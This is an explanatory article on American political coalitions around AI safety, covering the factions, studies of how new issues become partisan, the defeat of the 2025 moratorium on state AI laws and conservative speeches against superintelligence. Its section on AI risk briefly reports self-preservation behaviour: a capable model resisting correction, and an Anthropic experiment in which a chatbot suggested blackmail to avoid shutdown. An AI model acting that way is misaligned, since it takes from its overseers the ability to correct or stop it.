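# Political coalitions around AI risk in the United States: populist, nationalist and technocratic cases for AI safety

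## The groups, their arguments and how an issue becomes partisan

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including a loss of human control over it. In the United States the field grew up among computer scientists, philosophers and wealthy technology donors. For most of its history, advocates worked through experts and officials and made little effort to reach voters. From 2025, populists on the right and left began arguing for restraints on AI, some because they fear the technology itself and others because they distrust the billionaires who own it. Safety advocates gained a far larger audience, along with allies who do not always share their reasons. The advocates have since argued over whether they can keep those allies without losing the trust of technical audiences or turning AI into one party's issue.

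### The argument for AI risk

Engineers train an advanced AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers score well, and they cannot fully check what goals or habits the training has produced. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so a capable model whose aims differ from its makers' may have a reason to resist correction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* mentions a small example, an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. People might lose all ability to correct a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at virtually all mental tasks. Safety advocates call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

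In April 2026 the Inquirer reported that most experts, in universities and in industry, saw no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole species. They thought the forecasts overrated existing systems and underrated the complexity of the real world. But by September, according to NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for slower development of more powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had backed the call. Their support does not settle the technical question, but it makes the worry hard to dismiss as one that only outsiders hold.

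### The insider strategy

Before 2025, AI safety advocates mostly sought policy through experts, evidence and direct work with officials instead of public mobilisation, an approach known as technocratic advocacy. The Inquirer reported that, over about a decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. The money also paid for training people who later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

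Much of the money came from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced the movement to Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s. Its followers first concentrated on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Some then reasoned that if future generations count, preventing a catastrophe that would cut off humanity's future may do more good than almost anything else, and they gave advanced AI higher priority. The chief funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

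EA and AI safety partly overlap. Many safety researchers have no ties to EA, and some people who once had ties play them down. Daniel Colson, who founded the AI Policy Institute in August 2023, had previously helped lead a project to start EA groups at every college. By the time Matsakis wrote about him, he was distancing himself from EA, which was still suffering from the arrest of one of its biggest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, on fraud charges.

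The grants went first to expert organisations. Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, received $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation got $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and the Center for AI Safety got $5.2 million. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", which prominent figures at leading AI companies signed.

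Open Philanthropy also paid to place a first class of 15 technology policy fellows, all working on AI or biosecurity, in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded at its start, continued the programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described its purpose as supplying technical knowledge that policymakers lack, while Politico called the placements a web of influence. It reported that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license advanced AI.

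The critics' main complaint was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench those companies because few others could comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that rules aimed at frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) would burden the richest firms most. Horizon denied screening applicants for belief in long-term risks, although a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also promised ideological diversity. The investigation's evidence on money and placements is solid, but its evidence that fellows shaped particular bills is thinner and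 rests largely on the programme's own job description and photographs from a Senate forum.

The strategy did produce policy. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, credits it with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and in the European Union's AI Act, and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading companies to test models. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its act. A president can rescind an executive order at will, and the field had built no constituency that could make doing so politically risky. Advocates have disagreed ever since about whether to keep working mainly as insiders.

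### Five groups

The American argument over AI has more than two sides, as McQue (2026) told NPR's audience in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the nonprofit Higher Ground Institute, counts six. Five groups are enough to follow the events of 2025 and 2026, though individuals move between them.

Technocratic safety advocates worry most about losing control of AI, and next about catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons. They want binding rules for the companies that build frontier models and want AI safety to be a bipartisan issue. Most are enthusiastic about technology, and the policy writer Anton Leicht calls them perhaps the most pro-technology camp among the tech right's adversaries. Some work at the companies they hope to restrain, which troubles a few fellow advocates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told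 the Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials in Trump's coalition who favour fast AI development and light regulation. Its members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Gage writes that they expect abundance from AI and believe that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. They want preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Several have made effective altruists their preferred opponent. Leicht, writing before the 2026 midterm elections, explained that the tech right offers a president expertise, business connections and money but brings few voters. It therefore does best on subjects that voters consider relatively unimportant. Once AI affects jobs, children or electricity prices,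 the tech right has to fight people inside its own coalition.

The populist right distrusts large technology companies. Its best-known voices are Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) describes Trump supporters who say AI could destroy humanity and who resent his closeness to Silicon Valley. Amy Kremer, the founder of Women for Trump, urged conservatives at a data center protest in West Virginia to push back. Bannon adds a nationalist argument that AI is a matter of American strength and sovereignty. He told NPR that he wants immediate executive action, then legislation, and in time perhaps a regulator like the old Atomic Energy Commission. He also wants to cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies. Expelling them would hit the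 research community hard. A Carnegie Endowment study found that of 100 top Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later. Bannon also distrusts the companies that ask for regulation, because new rules could protect the largest of them from competition. The Irish Times reports that he demands a pause in AI development, while NPR, which interviewed him, reports that he wants a slowdown and regulation but no halt to American work.

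The populist left, whose most prominent figure is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, is mainly concerned with who has power. An earlier edition of Gage's guide contrasts this with the other factions, which start from a view about what AI is. Left populists think most people would accept the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with the way it is being developed. They care about surveillance, deepfakes and job losses for their own sake, and also use these issues to recruit people for larger demands about wealth. Their main tactic is to push for a moratorium on new data centers, though some in the camp think this is the wrong fight. Their case is plainly populist because it sets ordinary people against an unaccountable elite, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

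Child-safety campaigners, labour unions and civil-rights researchers focus on harm that AI can do now. They fear chatbots that damage minors, employers who use AI to replace or monitor workers, and automated decisions that discriminate. They seek remedies in liability law, privacy rules and union contracts; Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI clauses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), one bill of the kind they favour, the AI LEAD Act from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products for liability purposes. Relations between these groups and the safety field have often been poor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico in 2023 that Congress gives technology very little attention and might act only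 once, so time spent on extinction takes time away from present harms. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can discuss both. The safety field uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, Gage notes, while these groups use it to mean preventing bias and discrimination, so people who all endorse "AI safety" may have little else in common.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

None of these disputes divides exactly along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that legislators have no party line to follow on a new issue because its meaning isn't settled. Certain features of the debate, which they call partisan triggers, can then supply one. To identify these triggers, the three political scientists surveyed state legislators and examined the hearings, testimony and votes behind AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between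 2019 and 2022.

The way a problem is defined can make an issue partisan. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on the software that courts use to assess whether a defendant should go free before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that such tools were free of racial bias, but opponents denied that the bias existed. He then argued for transparency, saying nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. Legislators dropped the bias requirement, and the bill, which had barely made it out of committee, passed unanimously.

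The choice of policy tool can also make an issue partisan. A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews, and it passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though it contained no enforcement provisions. By October 2026, federal preemption of state laws was dividing the parties in national politics. Blair Levin, a former Democratic official, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats would refuse a bill that broadly overrode state laws and that Trump was unlikely to sign one that left them alone.

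Legislators judge a bill partly by who takes part in the debate over it. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or sought radical changes. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, no academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted yes. The mix of witnesses may have affected the votes, but the bills also differed in subject and in whether they regulated companies or government, so the comparison cannot isolate that effect.

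The last trigger is the policy area an issue falls into. Political scientists call each area a policy subsystem. It has its own regular participants, favoured tools and long-running disputes, and a new issue tends to inherit them. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which Jacobson and colleagues think kept it from becoming another fight over criminal justice.

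Advocates can exploit this through "subsystem shopping", which means pursuing a goal in whichever policy area is most receptive to it. The older term "venue shopping" refers to choosing an institution, such as a court or a committee. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union brought up a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The example moved the discussion from criminal justice to government's use of software in general, and legislators who had opposed the bill took an interest. Advocates can also have commercial motives. The trade association for bail insurers, whose business the risk software threatened, helped draft the Idaho bill.

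Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Of these, 96% wanted AI carefully managed and 65% preferred to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on formal regulation and particular uses.

| Position of state legislators, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans |
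|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks exceed benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks exceed benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks exceed benefits: automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks exceed benefits: policing | 51% | 18% |
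| Risks exceed benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Republicans also ranked private companies much higher as advisers than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average among seven kinds of adviser, which is somewhat encouraging for technocratic advocates. Yet the authors warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat may vote for a notification rule as a first step towards a stronger law, while a Republican may vote for the same rule to prevent one.

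These percentages should be read with caution. Democrats made up a third of the sample, so the figures for them are based on roughly 43 offices. Nobody from California or Texas replied. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of partisanship. The largest limitation is that the survey closed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its questions covered policing, weapons, cars and hiring, but not superintelligence, loss of human control or preemption, so it doesn't show how legislators respond to the arguments that safety advocates now make.

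The authors expected the bipartisan window to narrow as lobbying became better organised and AI became tied to issues that one party already owned. By September 2026 that had happened only in part. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, found that neither party had yet claimed the issue and that Democratic leaders were reluctant to take it up beyond data centers. The sharpest split that month was within the Republican coalition, between Trump and supporters such as Bannon, and a theory of how two parties move apart is less useful for explaining a dispute inside one of them.

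## The defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

The split within Trump's coalition first decided the outcome of a bill in the summer of 2025. Republican leaders in Congress wanted to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years, but a few Republican senators joined the Democrats to block the plan. Congress had passed little AI legislation, so state laws on matters such as deepfakes, robocalls and rent-setting software made up most of the country's AI regulation.

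### From a think tank to the budget bill

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with some funding from Google and Amazon. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules. That December a bipartisan House task force raised a milder version, in which Congress would override state laws with a strong federal standard. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the task force, said in February 2025 that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing". OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then asked the Trump administration for various forms of preemption.

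The House Republicans' moratorium included no federal standard, so it gave many of the companies more than they had requested. An anonymous technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies had all wanted a blanket ban on state AI laws but feared looking greedy, while Andreessen Horowitz simply asked for one.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* noted that this applied to both existing and new laws, and affected hiring, housing and government benefits. The exceptions were narrow. They included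 measures that promote innovation and laws that apply to everyone, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, as Sullivan (2025) reported in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*.

Supporters argued that companies could not sensibly follow fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed out that state bills contained 57 different definitions of AI. When Obsolete's reporter asked for two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, Chilson offered none. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, later gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they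 would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Why four Republican senators were enough

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans had 53 seats, so they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes provisions from these bills if they are mainly about policy rather than money, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on whether each provision complies.

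A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal broadband money would have to stop regulating AI. The parliamentarian accepted this version, which surprised even people who had spent decades in the Senate.

The rewrite got the moratorium past the Byrd rule, but opponents warned that under the new text states could also lose their share of the existing $42 billion broadband programme, which pays for internet access in underserved areas. The parliamentarian reopened the question, and the revised text put a state's existing share at risk only if the state accepted some of the new money. Rural Republican states still had the most to lose. Obsolete put Montana's broadband allocation at 22% of its state budget and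 New York's at 0.3%.

The simple majority also worked against Cruz, because opponents needed only a majority to pass an amendment striking the section. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to vote for one. If all 47 did, they would need four Republicans to join them, since a tie defeats an amendment. The Tribune named Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as the four fiercest Republican opponents.

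The House margin was just as thin. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill in May and now promised to vote against it if it came back with the moratorium still in it. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that one member could hold out. He expected the president and party leaders to put "unbelievable pressure" on her.

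### What the opponents objected to

Greene opposed the moratorium mainly on states' rights grounds. On June 3 she admitted that she had not known it was in the bill, and she called it a violation of states' power to make their own laws. She was also one of the few politicians to mention dangerous machines. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes her refusing to vote for "the development of Skynet", the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

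Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counsellor, objected to the moratorium on behalf of children. Texas had just passed laws to protect them from AI-generated abuse images, and its legislature meets only every other year, so it could not have responded to the moratorium until 2027. Paxton told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she favoured light regulation but that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

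On June 27, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors sent a letter to congressional leaders. They praised the rest of the bill and endorsed American dominance in AI, but said the moratorium would suspend sensible state protections, such as Arkansas's rules on the use of a person's likeness and Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. They also objected to burying such a large change in a budget bill without public debate.

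Hawley and Bannon objected to the companies. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that Republicans like Hawley disliked giving Big Tech special treatment. Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast to remove the provision, in a separate bill if necessary. Bannon told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that he opposed "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". He named Sam Altman, Elon Musk, David Sacks and Dario Amodei, even though Amodei had also attacked the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. According to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, many other conservatives believed that social media companies had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections, and they saw no reason to trust the same industry with AI.

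Unions worried about jobs. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, said the moratorium would stop every state from protecting workers against automation. The Writers Guild of America East told members to phone their senators. Democrats spoke mostly about consumers. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said he was holding broadband money hostage. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Ed Markey of Massachusetts accused the other side of selling out children and local communities to enrich technology billionaires.

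By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, had also come out against the provision. They agreed that states should be free to act, but their reasons otherwise had little in common.

### The five-year compromise

Blackburn cared most about children and about Tennessee's music industry, which had championed the ELVIS Act, a state law against copying an artist's voice without consent. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* repeats a Politico report that Blackburn also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

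That night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published an analysis of the new text. A state law kept its exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. But legislators had written many of these laws specifically to deal with AI, as a coalition of more than 130 organisations explained in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Because such laws burden AI by design, a company could sue over almost any of them, including the ones Blackburn meant to save.

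Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the White House, called Bannon and told him the compromise was worse than the original. They spent much of the day attacking it on Bannon's show as "AI amnesty", and Davis says 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn and offered her his audience's support if she backed out. At about 8 p.m. she announced that she could not accept Cruz's text because it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike section 40012.

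Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the opponents to an unofficial 50 votes, by Nguyen's account, and Susan Collins of Maine then became the fourth Republican to oppose the moratorium. Its supporters hoped Trump would issue a statement that would win back loyal Republicans. Cruz later said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". But Davis had been urging the president and his staff to stay out of it, and Trump published nothing. At around 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment to remove the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted for it. The Senate then passed the budget bill by 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

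Bannon claimed credit, and Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described them. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. She spoke of "problems with the language", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Her remark fits the lawyers' analysis better than the phone campaign. The analysis and the calls reached her office within the same day, and either might have failed without the other.

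The final count is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Chilson, who supported it, said afterwards that Republican leaders lost control of their members when Blackburn changed her mind, and that they needed to reunite them before the vote on the whole bill. They decided that everyone should vote to remove the provision, so that nobody had to go on record defending something that was going to fail. The plan was for 100 to 0, but Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, reportedly because he was opposing all amendments on principle. Chilson called the result a "really close win" for the other side. He had a reason to play down his defeat, but Nguyen's count supports him, since the fourth Republican joined the opposition only late on Monday evening. The evidence shows firm opposition only from the Democrats and about four Republicans.

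### What the safety organisations contributed

Safety groups had worked against the moratorium since the spring. In May, Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, led a coalition of 77 organisations against it, together with the children's media charity Common Sense Media (2025) and two youth and child-safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied members of Congress. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI with helping to change Blackburn's mind. It admits that less than a day before her reversal, it had written that the safety field kept losing every major policy fight.

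AI safety groups won largely with arguments from other causes. Americans for Responsible Innovation talked to Congress about states' rights and consumer protection. Encode signed a coalition letter that ended with an appeal on behalf of families, children and creators. The Alliance for Secure AI, a new nonprofit, came closer to the main worry of AI safety advocates. It prepared advertisements about AI "going rogue" for conservative viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax, using past warnings by conservative politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz.

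In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz (2025) found that almost nobody who opposed the moratorium had spoken about existential or catastrophic risk, though the podcaster Joe Rogan was an exception. Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers those risks the most important ones, presumed that concern about them had influenced people in the background. He was glad the moratorium was defeated but thought the debate was terrible because neither side had offered a long-term plan for governing advanced AI.

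Transformer drew a harsher conclusion, that safety groups can win when their interests match those of stronger groups but should expect to lose when the interests diverge. According to the article, Congress would probably have passed a moratorium confined to laws like SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, that would have made the largest AI developers guard against catastrophic harm. Nobody can test this directly, but Blackburn's conduct is good evidence for it. She had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as she believed it would spare laws on children and artists.

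Mowshowitz argued that opponents of a bad bill may honestly raise every objection to it, including ones that are not their own main concern, but that people who want to pass a good bill should say why they really want it. A reader replied that the lesson of the episode seemed to be the opposite, that advocates should add things they do not care about, or use arguments they do not believe, to build as large an alliance as possible. The vote is not evidence for either view, because the coalition never had to agree on a law of its own. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise said of the whole alliance that it is easy to agree on "what we don't want".

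The push for the moratorium may also have weakened the industry's support among Democrats. National Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had helped to defeat SB 1047. The companies had now sought a ban on nearly all state rules through a Republican bill, with Cruz as its spokesman, and Obsolete's consultant thought this had made it harder for such Democrats to oppose any AI regulation. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which would require safety testing of powerful models, and the state's two senators had not publicly opposed it.

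### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption continued their efforts. Within days, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. In August, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

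In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass, and Trump backed the idea. Many of the same conservatives objected again. Hawley and Greene spoke out, as did Republican governors Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida (Justin, *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*). UnHerd (2025) described an alliance that ranged from Bannon to Newsom.

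A draft executive order leaked in the same month. Lawyers and policy specialists thought it was too broad and possibly illegal, and noted how much power it would shift from several agencies to Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. The conservative Institute for Family Studies circulated an article on the leak titled *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws — and it blew up in his face* (2025). The Democratic representative Doris Matsui (2025) opposed both the order and the defence bill provision in a letter to congressional leaders.

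Congress did not enact preemption, but Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, which revived Cruz's method without a vote in Congress. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Under the order, the administration has to beat a state in court or pressure its legislators.

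In early 2026 Republican lawmakers in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced bills that would make large AI developers publish safety plans. On February 12 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to that state's bill, by Representative Doug Fiefia, and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Many factors affect a primary, but defying the White House did not prevent Fiefia from winning this one.

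Some conservatives took the administration's side. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to show that Encode and another safety nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, had hired lobbyists in all three states and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska by mid-March. Encode had also given $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced the bill. The article stressed the groups' ties to liberal donors, and both groups replied that they work with legislators of either party. The groups lobbied for the bills, but the records do not establish that this was why Republican legislators supported them. Still, the records gave opponents a way to present the bills as a project of the left.

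The administration tried other ways to limit state AI laws in 2026. On March 20 the White House published a framework for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

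In Congress, Obernolte worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the Great American AI Act. Their June 4 draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits of the leading laboratories. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A letter opposing the freeze was signed by 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia.

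The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would block the kind of state law that safety advocates had sought in Utah by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their protections for minors, the issue that had motivated Blackburn. Transformer had predicted that Congress would accept a similar bargain, but this bill also contains federal safety rules.

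The situation changed again on November 3, 2026, when Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan proposed turning the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that federal law would override weaker state rules and leave stricter ones in place. As of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast, in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), asks whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state rules they face now.

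At a debate in Washington on December 1, Schruers said the industry wanted one consistent standard, not preemption for its own sake. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He rejected another three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI", and said he would reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature's next session.

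## The 2025 National Conservatism Conference and the religious and nationalist case against superintelligence

The conservatives who fought the moratorium talked mostly about states' rights, children and Big Tech. Two months after the Senate vote, some of them gathered at a Washington hotel for the fifth National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), held from September 2 to 4, 2025. Several speakers attacked the attempt to build superintelligence, or the ideology they saw behind it, as an offence against God, the family and the nation.

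National conservatives believe that the independent nation, with its own borders, religion and customs, is the proper basis of political life. The Israeli-American philosopher Yoram Hazony started the conference in 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement*, and JD Vance spoke at several before he became vice president. *National Conservatism*, by Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues, sets out the movement's principles, which include public life rooted in Christianity wherever Christians are the majority, more support for the traditional family and much tighter immigration. National conservatives accept free enterprise but condemn transnational corporations that show little loyalty to any nation, and they oppose handing the authority of elected governments to supranational bodies.

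Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this statement. It calls for a Cold War-style research programme because China is overtaking the West in fields crucial to defence. Its signatories include Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the defence software company Palantir.

About 1,200 people registered for the 2025 conference, including many Trump administration staff. Discussions of technology at earlier conferences were about censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Nguyen found in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half of the 2025 panels dealt explicitly with technology, and that almost every speaker distrusted the industry.

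### The speeches

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who gave the first speech, said there was no such thing as a transhuman conservative. Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and disease.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the most direct case against superintelligence in a talk titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". He started with extinction and the difficulty of checking what training has produced. He said one person would need about 130,000 years to read a model's trillion or so internal connections aloud. He estimated the chance of extinction at well above 50%.

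Miller then set extinction aside, because he finds that many listeners consider it too speculative or distant. He spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if humanity survived. He said that AI tutors would let a few companies shape the next generation's beliefs, and that AI companions would be so attractive that young people would lose interest in marrying one another. He compared AI systems to immigrants who multiply without limit, never assimilate and take everyone's job.

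Miller argued that the new jobs economists usually expect from new technology would not protect workers, because a superintelligence would learn any new job faster than a person could retrain for it. Families would then live on welfare funded by AI companies, with no guarantee that the companies would keep paying. The argument holds if AI can do every task more cheaply than a person can, which Miller builds into his definition, but it would fail if people still wanted other people to do certain jobs.

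Miller asked for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, enforced through regulation and treaties. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatise its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He did not oppose all AI, and mentioned that he advises a matchmaking company that uses it.

Later that day, at the end of a panel on heroism, Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who had just compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared almost nothing with national conservatism. He called people in the industry secular, globalist transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and thought of humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning a small program that starts a larger one. Sankar partly agreed, saying that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled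 a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at any mental task. But he said that Americans could use AI without accepting a transhumanist future.

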